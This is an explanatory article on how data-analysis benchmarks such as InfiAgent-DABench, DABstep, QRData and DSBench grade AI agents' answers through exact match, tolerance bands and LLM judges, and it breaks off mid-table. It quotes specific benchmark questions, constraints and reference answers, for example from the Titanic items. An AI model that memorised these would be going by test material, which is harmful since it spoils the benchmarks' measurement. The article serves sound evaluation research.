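# How data-analysis benchmarks grade AI answers when several analyses are valid

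## Why one dataset can support several valid analyses

A data-analysis benchmark is a fixed set of datasets and questions, with a scoring procedure, for measuring how well AI systems analyse data. Most of the systems tested are agents, which are language models that write code, run it on the data and read the results before choosing the next step. Scoring a simple calculation, such as the mean of a column, is easy, but scoring answers to research questions is much harder because competent analysts often apply different methods to the same data and reach different answers.

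One such question is whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) uses it to test AI agents. The question comes from a study of human analysts, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), which gave the same data to volunteers. Twenty-nine teams, with 61 members in total, completed the project.

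The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had played under during their careers. Two raters scored each player's skin tone on a five-point scale wherever the organisers had a photograph. The teams chose which cases to leave out, which other variables to control for, and what statistical model to fit. Before submitting final results, they read and criticised one another's methods without seeing the estimates, and could then revise their own.

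The organisers expressed every result as an odds ratio, here the odds of a red card for players at the darkest end of the scale divided by the odds for players at the lightest end. A value of 1 means no difference. The 29 estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, or odds 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players. Twenty teams (69%) found a statistically significant positive relationship, nine (31%) found no significant relationship, and none found a significant negative one. The full range somewhat overstates the disagreement, because 24 of the 29 estimates lie between 1.02 and 1.48, and the highest had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. Even so, someone who read only one randomly chosen team's report would have had almost a one-in-three chance of reading that there was no significant effect.

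The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Every team accounted for the number of games in which a player had met a referee. Twenty also controlled for the player's position, 11 for height and 6 for goals scored, while three used no other controls. Fifteen teams fitted logistic models, six fitted Poisson models (a standard choice for counts), six fitted linear models and two used less common methods.

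Differences in skill explain little of this variation. Of the nine teams with clearly stronger statistical credentials, 78% reported a significant effect, compared with 68% of the other teams, and the estimates varied about as much in both groups. Silberzahn and colleagues also asked analysts who knew each technique to rate how well each team had dealt with seven possible statistical problems. Those ratings barely correlated with the size of the estimate (r = 0.06).

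If a benchmark stored the median, 1.31, as the correct answer and gave credit only for that number, two of the 29 teams would pass. If it instead gave credit for finding a positive and significant relationship, 20 would pass and nine would fail, possibly for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

A larger experiment produced an even wider split. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams submitted 89 conclusions (some submitted two). They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and judged in 12 that the data could not test it. The organisers catalogued the teams' decisions and analysed the 107 that were common enough. Those decisions and the researchers' characteristics together left 95.2% of the variance in the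 numerical results unexplained.

Projects like these may have picked questions on which analysts were especially likely to disagree. To avoid this, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al., 2026) took one claim from each of 100 randomly sampled published studies. At least five analysts reanalysed the data behind each claim, for 504 reanalyses in total. Measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), only 34% of the new estimates fell within 0.05 of the original, and 57% fell within 0.20. But 74% of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original paper, and just 2% found the opposite effect. The analysts had the original papers, which may have pulled their choices towards the published ones, so agreement between independent analyses could be lower. Even so, a benchmark that compares numbers will find far more disagreement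 than one that compares conclusions.

### Valid choices, different wordings and mistakes

Two answers to the same question can differ because the analysts made different valid decisions, because they expressed the same decision differently, or because one of them made a mistake. A good grader accepts different valid decisions and different wording, but doesn't give credit for mistakes.

An analytic decision is a single choice within an analysis, such as which variable to control for, how to transform a column or which model to fit. An analysis is valid, or justifiable, when competent analysts would defend its decisions on statistical and subject-matter grounds, even if they would have chosen differently. For example, if defenders draw more red cards than forwards, and skin tone is unevenly spread across positions, then part of the raw difference in red cards between dark- and light-skinned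 players comes from the positions they play. A team that wants to know how referees treat otherwise similar players will control for position, while a team that reads the question literally, as one about who gets more cards, can leave it out. Aczel and colleagues count this sort of ambiguity in the research question among the main reasons analysts' results vary.

Analysts can also disagree about whether a decision is valid. Ten of the soccer teams had controlled for a player's league or club. The dataset recorded both only at the time of collection, but the red cards covered whole careers, during which many players had probably moved. One team's leader noticed that these controls might account for some of the non-significant results, and an argument followed over whether including them was defensible. The organisers asked the ten teams to rerun their models without league and club, then let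 each team choose which version to keep. Four teams still had club in their final model.

Differences in how analysts express the same result or method are more superficial, but a simple grader can handle them just as badly. One team analysing the soccer data reported a Cohen's d of 0.10, which the organisers converted to an equivalent odds ratio of 1.21. Gu and colleagues give the example of two analysts who both want to control for a player's build, but one writes "player physicality" and the other writes "how physically imposing the player is". Two programs can also perform independent steps in a different order and produce identical tables.

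Human experts make mistakes often enough that a grader has to expect them. When Breznau and colleagues reran the code from the immigration experiment, they could not reproduce some teams' findings. Some of the code contained errors, and some ran a different model from the one the team had intended. Several results and conclusions changed after the teams learned of these problems.

Specialists also sometimes disagree about what counts as a mistake. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalyzed the same experiment and reported that the researchers' ideology had influenced their results. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but traced the association to a coding error that in effect dropped 80 data points from four teams. They also objected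 to the outcome measure and the weighting scheme, which are closer to matters of choice. Borjas and Breznau have published a reply, and the dispute is still open.

A grader that sees only the final number often can't tell whether the analysis behind it was valid. An odds ratio of 1.12 could come from the logistic regression with six control variables that one research team ran on the soccer data, or from a botched attempt at the analysis that gave another team 1.31. To tell the two apart, the grader needs the code or at least a description of the analytic decisions. Without either, it will reject valid work along with the errors if it is strict, or accept errors if it is lenient.

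### Reference answers, judges and F1

Most graders compare the agent's answer with a stored reference answer, also called the gold answer or label. When both answers are numbers or single words, an ordinary program can compare them.

When an answer's wording can vary, benchmark designers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge receives the reference, the agent's answer and instructions, and returns a verdict. It can match the two descriptions of a player's build, which a character-by-character text comparison cannot. Because the judge can make mistakes, researchers check its verdicts against those of human graders.

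Some references are lists rather than single answers, and an agent may match part of a list. Three measures describe how well it did:

- Precision is the share of what the agent submitted that matches the reference.
- Recall is the share of the reference that the agent's submission matches.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), or 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the reference for the red-card question lists five control variables: position, height, weight, age and number of victories. An agent controls for position, height, age and goals scored. Three of its four variables match, so precision is 3/4, or 0.75. The reference has five variables, so recall is 3/5, or 0.60. F1 is then 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

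The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so it is hard to score well by submitting only a few safe choices. An agent that submitted only the player's position would have perfect precision and a recall of 0.20. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.60, but the F1 is 0.33.

All of these measures depend on how complete the reference list is. Six of the 29 human teams controlled for goals scored, but the list leaves that choice out, so the agent in the example loses precision for making it, whether or not it is defensible.

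### Four benchmarks and what they compare

Four benchmarks published in 2024 handle the problem in different ways. *InfiAgent-DABench* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contains 257 questions about 52 data files from the code-sharing site GitHub. *DSBench* (2024) combines 466 analysis questions from ModelOff, a financial-modelling competition, with 74 prediction tasks from Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site. *DiscoveryBench* (2024) contains 264 tasks derived from published research and 903 synthetic ones. *BLADE* has only 12 research questions, each with its own dataset, but human experts independently analysed each one.

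| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What the agent submits | What the grader compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiAgent-DABench, by Hu and colleagues | A data file and a question, with constraints on the method and a required answer format | One or more named values in that format | A stored value for each |
| *DSBench*, analysis tasks | An introduction, data files and a question | An answer | A reference answer, for sameness of meaning |
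| *DSBench*, modelling tasks | A task description, training data, test data and a sample submission | A file of predictions for the test data | The true values, which the agent never sees |
| *DiscoveryBench* | One or more datasets, a description of the data and a discovery goal | A hypothesis, optionally with the workflow behind it | A reference hypothesis, on its context, variables and relationship |
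| BLADE, by Gu and colleagues (full-analysis task) | A research question and a dataset | A list of variables, a function that transforms the data and a function that specifies a statistical model | A collection of decisions that experts accepted as justifiable |

InfiAgent-DABench, DiscoveryBench and the analysis half of DSBench all rely on one reference answer per question, so they needed questions with only one right answer. InfiAgent-DABench added instructions about method until a single answer remained. DiscoveryBench phrased each goal to lead to one hypothesis. DSBench took its analysis questions, which are multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank, from a competition that already had an answer key.

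In DSBench's modelling tasks, the agent can use any method because a program can check its predictions against the true values. The red-card question has no known true odds ratio to check an answer against, so Gu and colleagues grade the decisions that make up an analysis. They count a decision as correct if it matches one that their experts were willing to defend.

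## Rewriting open questions so that one exact answer is correct: InfiAgent-DABench

InfiAgent-DABench deals with several valid answers by changing the questions. Hu and colleagues wanted a program to score agents without human graders or an LLM judge. They had little confidence in LLM judges because GPT-4's ratings matched human experts' ratings only about 67% of the time in a pilot on open questions. So they turned each open question into a closed-form question, which specifies the method and output format so tightly that only one answer should be correct. The program then only has to check whether the agent's short answer is identical to the correct one.

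### From a data file to a closed-form question

Hu and colleagues started with CSV files (tables stored as plain text) from GitHub. They kept files that described a meaningful situation, were mostly in English, and had more than five columns and at least 20 rows. Most files were too long to give to a language model whole, so GPT-3.5 summarized each file's columns, data types and any missing values.

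The team also interviewed professional data analysts to decide what the questions should cover, and settled on seven topics: summary statistics, distributions, correlations, outliers, data preprocessing, feature engineering (making new columns out of existing ones) and machine learning. They left out data visualisation because a chart can hardly have one exact answer. GPT-4 then wrote the questions for each file in a single conversation, to avoid repeats. It started with three simple questions on one topic each, then wrote two harder sets of three.

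These questions still left decisions to the analyst. One was to find the outliers in a column of credit limits using the Z-score method, which measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean. It did not specify how many standard deviations make an outlier. GPT-4 then added constraints and format requirements to every question. For this one, it added a cut-off of three standard deviations and a requirement to give the number of outliers as `@outliers[outliers_count]`. All answers follow the pattern `@answer_name[answer]` so that a program can find them. Each named value counts as one subquestion.

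The reference answers came from OpenAI's Advanced Data Analysis, a commercial agent that runs code on uploaded files. It answered every question three times, and the team kept an answer only if all three attempts agreed. This probably removed many ambiguous questions, since different readings tend to produce different answers. But an agent can make the same mistake three times, and the rule also favours questions that this early agent could answer consistently. In the conference version of the paper, Hu and colleagues list their reliance on OpenAI's tool as a limitation that could affect the benchmark's impartiality.

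Finally, three people with mathematical and programming skills checked every item against a yes-or-no questionnaire.

| What the experts checked | Share of items that passed |
|---|---|
| The file suits data analysis | 98% |
| The question, constraints and format are natural and consistent | 95% |
| The question is worth asking | 98% |
| The constraints are strict enough for a unique answer | 94% |
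| The file contains the data that the question needs | 98% |
| The reference answer is correct and in the required format | 93% |
| All of the above | 85% |

The team discarded every item that failed any of these tests. The 7% of reference answers that failed had all passed the three-attempt rule, so the human check caught problems that the rule missed. One rejected question required a machine-learning model to predict a column in which every value was the same. Its reference answer was a perfect score on all four measures. Another was about a stock-market volatility index "on the given dates" but gave no dates.

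Hu and colleagues also had experts write 54 questions, which other experts rated alongside GPT-4's without knowing which were which. The ratings differed most on how strictly the questions limited the answer to a single one, where GPT-4's questions averaged 4.74 out of 5 and the human ones 4.14. Hu and colleagues count this in GPT-4's favour, and it is an advantage for exact matching. It also suggests that analysts who write questions for other analysts tend to leave some decisions open.

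The 257 public questions contain 461 subquestions, and 150 of the questions involve only one of the seven topics. The full collection has 603 questions from 124 files, but Hu and colleagues keep the rest private so that it doesn't leak into new models' training data.

### How the grader checks an answer

Hu and colleagues illustrate the grading with a file about passengers on the *Titanic*. The question asks the agent to create a column called FamilySize by adding two existing columns, one for siblings and spouses aboard and one for parents and children. The agent must then calculate the Pearson correlation between FamilySize and Fare. Pearson's correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. The constraints repeat the method and forbid any further cleaning or preprocessing. The answer then goes through these steps:

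1. The agent receives the file, the question and the constraints, but not the format requirements. It writes Python code, runs it and gets 0.20510382556972825.
2. It reports in ordinary prose that the correlation is approximately 0.205, a weak positive relationship.
3. GPT-3.5 receives this response and the format requirements, along with an example of correct formatting, and produces `@correlation_coefficient[0.21]`.
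4. A regular expression, which is a pattern for searching text, extracts the value 0.21.
5. The program compares it with the reference answer, also 0.21, and marks the question correct.

Exact match gives no credit for close answers, so 0.205 would fail. So would 0.20, which GPT-3.5 would have produced if it had rounded the agent's already rounded figure down.

A question with several subquestions counts as correct only if every value matches. Another *Titanic* question asks for the mean, median and standard deviation of fares in each of three passenger classes. The reference answer printed in the paper has eight of these nine values (the third-class median is missing), and an agent that gets seven of the eight right scores the same as one that gets none. If an agent had a 95% chance of getting each value right, independently of the others, it would get all eight right only 66% of the time.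 Real errors tend to cluster, since misreading one column can make several values wrong, so the actual pass rate would usually be higher.

Grading depends on a language model, GPT-3.5, for the third step but not for the verdict. Hu and colleagues added this step because most models struggled to follow the format. To measure its effect, they also ran four models without it, giving each the format requirements along with the question.

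| Model | Accuracy with reformatting | Accuracy without reformatting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.99% | 72.76% |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 59.92% | 44.75% |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 37.50% | 18.29% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.67% | 6.23% |

Without GPT-3.5 reformatting the answers, GPT-4 loses about six points and Mistral-7B loses more than 32. The two weakest models also change order, with Qwen-14B well ahead of Mistral-7B when each formats its own answers and slightly behind when GPT-3.5 formats them. Without reformatting, the benchmark would largely have measured whether weaker models could follow the required answer format.

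GPT-3.5 might alter an answer while reformatting it. The team checked 50 randomly chosen responses by hand and found that GPT-3.5 had put every one into the required format. This is reassuring, but finding no errors in only 50 cases is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%, which is as large as the gain GPT-4 gets from reformatting.

### The decisions that the constraints take away

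Some of the constraints settle details that would otherwise cause pointless failures. Standard deviation has two common formulas, one for a population and one for a sample, and two of the most popular Python libraries use different ones by default. The reference answer for first-class fares is 80.86, from the population formula. If the file had 200 first-class passengers, the sample formula would give about 81.06, which would fail an exact match. Naming the formula in a constraint prevents this and has almost no drawback, because few conclusions would depend on the difference.

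Other constraints remove choices that matter to the analysis. In the prompt for this step, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to be so precise that solvers would not have to "determine the statistical methods or parameters by themselves". In the FamilySize question, an agent doesn't need to consider whether a few very expensive tickets might distort Pearson's correlation, or whether a rank-based measure would be safer. The constraints also forbid converting fares to a price per person, which an analyst might sensibly want to do if they knew that one *Titanic* ticket could cover a whole family. Without that conversion, large families would seem to pay more simply because they were buying for more people.

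In a third question about the same file, the agent must use linear regression to predict which passengers survived. Most analysts would choose logistic regression for a yes-or-no outcome, but an agent that did so would break the instructions and get credit only if its accuracy happened to round to the reference value of 0.78. The question also doesn't specify the cut-off for turning linear regression's numeric outputs, such as 0.63, into predictions of survived or died. Most people would choose 0.5, so the omission may never have caused trouble, but it shows how hard it is to list every decision in advance.

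GPT-4 could rewrite the red-card question in the same way, but it would have to name a statistical model, a list of control variables and a rule for leaving out cases. If the 29 teams had all followed those instructions correctly, they would have reported the same odds ratio, and exact match could have graded their answers. But the test would no longer have included their judgement about how to analyse the data, which made their estimates differ.

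The agent still has to find the right columns, write code that runs and recover from errors. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 ran into error messages on 59 of the 257 questions and still answered 42 of those correctly, whereas GPT-3.5 ran into them on 77 and answered only 36 of those correctly. The benchmark can therefore separate agents by how well they carry out a specified analysis, but it is a weak test of whether they could have specified a good one.

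### When the required rule is wrong

A constraint can also require a conclusion that the statistics don't support. The prompt that Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 included a model example of good constraints, for a question about whether danceability and energy are related. The solver has to calculate Pearson's r and its p-value, then classify the relationship as follows:

- If p is below 0.05 and r is at least 0.5 in size, the relationship is "linear".
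- If p is below 0.05 and r is smaller than 0.5 in size, the relationship is "nonlinear".
- If p is 0.05 or more, the answer is "none".

The second rule is a mistake. A small r can come from a curved relationship, but also from a straight-line relationship with a lot of scatter. Suppose y equals x plus random noise whose standard deviation is three times that of x. The relationship is linear by construction, but r will be about 1/√(1 + 9), or 0.32. With 100 data points, a correlation of that size is clearly significant, so the rule would label the relationship "nonlinear".

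The rule can also misclassify a curve. If y equals x² and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, r is about 0.97, so the rule would give "linear". To tell a line from a curve, an analyst would plot the data or test whether a curved model fits better, because r can be high for both.

An agent that follows the rule gets full credit for a false description of the data. If an agent instead looks at a plot and reports a weak linear relationship, it gets that subquestion wrong. Because every subquestion has to match, it then fails the whole question, even if its correlation and p-value are both right. Its answer would be more useful to someone who wants to know how the two variables are related, though one could defend the grading as a fair test of following instructions, since the agent can see the rule.

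The example is a template rather than one of the 257 questions, so we can't tell from it how many of them contain the same rule. But GPT-4 was given it as a model for writing constraints. Doubtful classifications also appear elsewhere. Hu and colleagues illustrate the benchmark with a question about GDP per capita and life expectancy across countries. The regression has an R² of 0.67, meaning that GDP per capita accounts for two-thirds of the variation in life expectancy, and the reference answer describes this as a "poor fit". Many analysts would consider it a fairly strong relationship for a model with a single predictor.

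The questionnaire for the human check covered whether the constraints matched the question, whether they led to a unique answer and whether the reference answer was correct. It had no item directly about whether the rules in the constraints were statistically sound, so a reference answer that correctly applied a bad rule could pass every test.

### Scores in 2024 and 2026

Hu and colleagues tested 34 models for their 2024 paper. GPT-4 scored highest, answering 203 of the 257 questions correctly (78.99%). GPT-3.5 scored 60.70%, and the best openly available general model, Qwen-72B-Chat, scored 59.92%.

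Much higher scores soon followed. *Data Interpreter* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reported 94.9% for an agent that breaks a problem into a graph of smaller tasks and revises the graph as it works. But *DatawiseAgent* (2025), which presented a rival agent, reran that system with GPT-4o and reported 75.78%, 19 points lower.

Researchers have also changed the grader. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) replaces both the reformatting step and the regular expression with an LLM judge, so grades again depend on a judge's opinion, which the closed-form questions were meant to prevent. The two most useful sets of scores from 2026 come from papers that still use a program to compare answers but relax exact match. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a subset that excludes questions with faulty reference answers and questions that most models could answer without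 seeing the data. *GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) dropped 11 questions whose reference answers were missing or malformed, and tested a system that runs several agents in parallel, selects the best result and tries again if none seems good enough.

| Source | Questions | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 2024 | 257 | Exact match after reformatting | GPT-4: 78.99% |
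| Nie and colleagues, January 2026 | Cleaned subset | Exact match with a slight numerical tolerance | Kimi K2: 92.82%; GPT-4o: 92.26%; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 91.71%; GPT-5.1 (high reasoning effort): 89.50% |
| Picariello and colleagues, November 2026 | 246 | Numbers within 1% or 0.01; text regardless of capitals | Qwen3.6-35B: 39.0% in a single run, 70.7% with two agents and up to four retries |

The scores from Nie and colleagues suggest that the benchmark can no longer separate strong models. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, finished ahead of GPT-5.1. The published percentages fit a subset of about 181 questions, which would put GPT-5.1 only six questions behind Kimi K2, the top scorer. Even a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, came close to the strong models after further training on 2,000 synthetic examples of data analysis raised its score from 64.47% to 86.19%. Stronger models have come out since, but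 top scores are already so high that the benchmark would be of little use for telling which of them is better.

The 39% that Picariello and colleagues report for a single run seems low, since Nie and colleagues measured 64% for a much smaller model from the same family. Much of the difference probably comes from Picariello and colleagues' set-up, which, among other things, required every program to return its result as a table in a fixed structure.

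Their data also show that a closed-form question fixes the value of an answer better than its presentation. Picariello and colleagues had four agents work on each question and compared the resulting tables. On average, a question produced 3.66 usable results, of which 2.32 were correct. Yet in 63.9% of the comparisons, no two tables matched in type, shape, columns and previewed contents. The agents often found the same correct number but laid it out differently, so a grader still has to extract the value before making even the simplest comparison.

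## Numerical tolerance: rounding rules and error bands

After extracting a number from an agent's answer, a grader needs a rule for how close that number must be to the reference answer. Requiring an exact match can reject correct answers, because computers store most decimals approximately. For example, Python computes 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004 instead of 0.3. Two correct programs can also get totals that differ in the last few digits if they add the same column in different orders. Many graders therefore accept any answer within a set range around the reference number, called a tolerance band.

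### Four rules for a close answer

Let x be the agent's number, r the reference and ε the tolerance. For example, r could be 0.2051, the correlation between family size and fare in the *Titanic* data.

- Equality after rounding to d decimals requires round(x, d) = round(r, d). With two decimals, it accepts answers from 0.205 up to, but not including, 0.215.
- An absolute-error rule requires |x − r| ≤ ε. With ε = 0.01, it accepts 0.1951 to 0.2151.
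- A relative-error rule requires |x − r| / |r| ≤ ε. With ε = 0.03, or 3%, it accepts 0.1989 to 0.2113.
- An accepted interval requires a ≤ x ≤ b. The benchmark's designer chooses both ends, so r need not be in the middle.

Under the rounding rule, 0.2049 and 0.2051 count as different answers because one rounds to 0.20 and the other to 0.21. Yet 0.2051 and 0.2149 count as the same answer, even though the gap between them is 49 times as large.

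Rounding twice makes this worse. Suppose the reference answer is 0.20, and an agent correctly calculates a correlation of 0.2049 but reports it as 0.205. If another program or a language model then rounds that to 0.21, exact-match grading marks the answer wrong. InfiAgent-DABench runs this risk because GPT-3.5 reformats figures that the agent may already have rounded. If values are spread evenly across the range, rounding to three decimals and then to two gives the wrong result for one value in 20. Keeping four decimals in the first step cuts this to one in 200.

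Rounding also depends on the software. Most people would round 0.205 up to 0.21, but Python's `round` function returns 0.2 because Python stores 0.205 as a number slightly below it. Allowing an error of 0.01 in two-decimal answers has the same weakness. A simple Python test of whether the difference is at most 0.01 accepts 0.21 against a reference of 0.20 but rejects 0.22 against 0.21, because the computed difference is slightly below 0.01 for the first pair and slightly above it for the second. It is safer to keep values unrounded until the comparison and to set the tolerance a little wider than the rounding it has to cover.

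### References near zero and changes of scale

A relative band shrinks with the reference. If r is 0.001, a 3% band runs only from 0.00097 to 0.00103, and if r is zero, the formula divides by zero. Programmers usually avoid the division by testing |x − r| ≤ ε|r| instead. An example in UK AISI's *custom scorers*, a coding guide from Britain's AI Security Institute, does this. But when r is zero, the test accepts only exactly zero, so a tiny floating-point residue still fails. (The example also takes the last number in the agent's output as its answer. If an agent wrote "r = 0.205, p < 0.001", the grader would compare 0.001 with the reference, and no sensible band could rescue the answer.)

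Absolute bands have the opposite problem and can be too wide when the reference value is small. With ε = 0.01 and a reference of 0.005, the band runs from −0.005 to 0.015, so an answer can have the wrong sign and still pass. For a reference p-value of 0.049, the same tolerance accepts 0.058, which is across the usual 0.05 significance threshold.

Some graders combine a relative and an absolute tolerance. Picariello and colleagues accept a number within either 1% or 0.01 of the reference. This leaves room for error when the reference is zero, where a relative tolerance alone allows none, but 0.01 is the looser limit whenever the reference is between −1 and 1. Their rule therefore applies the absolute tolerance to every correlation and p-value, with the weaknesses just described.

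A tolerance also means little unless the designer says whether it is relative or absolute. STACK's *Documentation*, for a system that marks students' mathematics, gives 0.05 as the default for both tests. If the reference answer is 2,000, the relative test allows an error of 100 and the absolute test allows an error of 0.05.

A correct percentage can also be marked wrong because of its unit. If the reference is 0.67 and the agent answers 67, meaning 67%, the relative error is 9,900%. Stating the unit in the question is a better solution than accepting answers 100 times too large or too small, which would also give credit for real hundredfold errors. It also makes the size of an absolute band clear, since 0.01 is one percentage point if the answer is a fraction and a hundredth of a point if it is a percentage.

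The same percentage tolerance can allow a wider or narrower range of results depending on which of two correct forms an analyst reports. Logistic regression estimates the logarithm of an odds ratio, and some analysts report that logarithm instead of the odds ratio itself. The median odds ratio from the soccer study was 1.31, so a 3% band would run from 1.27 to 1.35. A 3% band around its logarithm, 0.270, corresponds to odds ratios of only about 1.30 to 1.32.

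### The rules that benchmarks use

InfiAgent-DABench grades by exact match, with no error band, but later benchmarks often allow a margin for arithmetic noise. BLADE, for example, allows for floating-point differences.

*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 450 questions about data from the payments company Adyen. Its grader is designed to avoid both LLM judges and the brittleness of exact match, which would fail "$42.00" against "42". It strips currency symbols and thousands separators, then compares the numbers with a small tolerance for floating-point rounding. The paper's text gives 0.0001 as an example tolerance, but its pseudocode uses 0.01 and doesn't specify whether that is absolute or relative. Some questions ask for a fee rounded to two decimals. If the tolerance is absolute, a fee of 0.12 could pass against a reference of 0.13 with a tolerance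 of 0.01 but would fail with 0.0001. If it is relative, a tolerance of 0.01 would allow an error of about 12 on a total of 1,234.56.

The grader handles numbers inside text differently. It accepts a text answer if its similarity to the reference is above 0.95, a threshold meant to allow for typing errors. One question format asks for a card scheme followed by a fee. An answer longer than 20 characters can pass with one wrong character, even if that character is the first digit of the fee. As printed, the pseudocode would accept "TransactPlus: 923456.78" when the reference is "TransactPlus: 123456.78".

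Egg and colleagues tested the grader on 75 answers that two people had also marked, and it agreed with the final human verdict on all 75. The people judged each answer against the same stored reference, so this is good evidence that the grader matches answers as intended, but it can't show whether another answer was also defensible. The code may have changed since that test. The repository for Adyen's *DABstep* records a fix to the scoring script about seven months after the first upload, so scores from before and after it may not be strictly comparable. Adyen's *DABStep Leaderboard* describes the scoring rule only as "quasi exact match".

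Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *DSAgentBench*, test agents on 275 tasks in a full desktop environment. In their example, a Pearson correlation must be within 0.01 of the reference, and they too give floating-point variation as the reason for a tolerance. Floating-point variation justifies a far smaller tolerance, because Python's standard floating-point numbers carry about 16 significant digits and the resulting differences in a correlation usually appear well beyond the tenth decimal place. A margin of 0.01 is more useful for allowing for the agent's own rounding, but it can also hide a small change in which rows the agent included.

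Other designers set a rule for each task. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws 102 tasks from published research. One task requires a model that predicts drug toxicity and approval, and accepts any score from 0.77 up to a perfect 1 on a standard accuracy measure (ROC-AUC). Another asks when a person fell asleep, when they woke and how long they slept, and checks each answer with Python's `math.isclose`. With its default settings, that function allows a relative error of one part in a billion, so the answer for an eight-hour sleep would have to match to within about 29 microseconds. An agent would usually fail if it rounded to the nearest minute or used a different but reasonable definition of falling asleep.

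In *AgenticDataBench*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also have experts write a scoring function for each of 344 tasks. These functions can allow thresholds for numbers in tables and structured data files while requiring exact matches elsewhere. Experts can therefore choose a sensible margin for each quantity, such as a currency total or a correlation, but the variation makes the benchmark's overall strictness hard to summarise.

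QRData, the benchmark introduced in *Are LLMs Capable of Data-based Statistical and Causal Reasoning?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), is unusual in using an error band to allow for different analytic decisions. It has 411 questions, of which 163 need a numerical answer. It accepts numerical answers within 3% of the reference because different methods of estimating a causal effect give slightly different results. One question asks how much home visits by specialist doctors changed the cognitive test scores of premature infants. The reference answer, 4.02, comes from propensity score weighting, which reweights the children so that the visited and unvisited groups have similar backgrounds. The question doesn't name a method, and the band accepts answers from 3.90 to 4.14.

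QRData's 3% tolerance works if the valid methods agree that closely. But QRData also has questions about the average effect on treated people and on untreated people, which are different quantities from the average effect on everyone. When two of these are within 3% of each other, an agent can calculate the wrong one and pass.

Some benchmarks use an LLM judge to compare answers with the reference. DSBench's judge prompt specifies no error band. BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, also has a judge mark open answers right or wrong against an expert's solution, according to *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026). A judge may give different verdicts to two answers that are equally far from their references.

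| Benchmark | Rule for numbers | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| InfiAgent-DABench, Hu and colleagues, 2024 | Exact match | A program can grade answers without a person or an LLM judge |
| QRData, Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Within 3% | Methods of estimating causal effects differ slightly in their results |
| ScienceAgentBench, Chen and colleagues, 2024 | A criterion for each task, such as `math.isclose` or a minimum score | None given with the criteria |
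| DABstep, Egg and colleagues, 2025 | Within 0.0001 in the text, 0.01 in the pseudocode | Floating-point rounding |
| AgenticDataBench, Sun and colleagues, July 2026 | Thresholds for numerical columns and fields | None given with the scoring modes |
| DSAgentBench, Rahman and colleagues, August 2026 | Within 0.01 for a correlation | Floating-point variation |

### Why a band cannot recognise a valid decision

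An error band measures how far an answer is from the reference, which often has little to do with whether the analysis was valid. For example, the population formula for standard deviation divides by n, the number of values, and the sample formula divides by n − 1, so the sample result is larger by a factor of √(n / (n − 1)). If a question doesn't specify the formula, an analyst could often defend either.

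A plain mistake, by comparison, would be for the agent to calculate a mean that includes one missing value someone had entered as zero. The mean would be too low by a fraction 1/n, where n counts the zero.

| Rows | Difference between the two standard deviations | Error in the mean from one false zero | Verdict with a 1% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4% | 10% | Rejects both |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | Accepts both |

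The band rejects both the valid choice and the mistake in a ten-row file, and accepts both in a 1,000-row file. It judges both correctly only in files of 51 to 99 rows, and does so by coincidence. Changing the width doesn't solve the problem. A band of 5.5% would accept either standard deviation in a ten-row file, but it would also accept the false zero in any file with at least 19 rows. The files in InfiAgent-DABench average about 9,640 rows but can have as few as 20, so a single percentage would grade the same decision differently from one question to the next.

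For research questions, the band would have to be much wider. A band around the median would need a tolerance of about 22% to include the main cluster of soccer estimates, which runs from 1.02 to 1.48. That band would run from 1.02 to 1.60, so an agent could get full credit for reporting that dark-skinned players had almost the same odds of a red card as light-skinned players, or that their odds were 60% higher.

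A designer who knows where analysts will disagree can instead store several accepted values, each with a narrow band. If ten numbers have a population standard deviation of 10.00, their sample standard deviation is 10.54. A grader that stores both values can reject 10.30, which neither formula produces, whereas a single band covering both would accept it. This is practical for standard deviations because there are only two common formulas. For the red-card question, the designer would have to store a value for every defensible combination of control variables, statistical model and excluded cases.

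## Judging whether two answers mean the same, and scoring predictions by performance: DSBench

DSBench uses a different grader for each of its two kinds of task. For the 466 analysis questions, GPT-4o judges whether the agent's answer means the same as the stored one. For the 74 modelling tasks, a program measures how accurate the agent's predictions are. Neither grader restricts the agent's method, but the first accepts only one answer per question, while many different sets of predictions can score highly under the second.

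### Asking GPT-4o whether two answers match

An agent can answer a ModelOff question in any wording. GPT-4o then receives the question, the true answer and the agent's answer, and outputs True if the two answers match or False if they don't. It is not given the data files or the agent's code.

Suppose a question asks for a company's annual profit and the stored answer is $1,250,000. Exact match would reject all four of these answers, but an LLM judge can treat them differently.

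| Agent's answer | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| "The company makes a profit of $1.25 million." | True |
| "1,250, in thousands of dollars" | True |
| "$1,249,600" | Uncertain |
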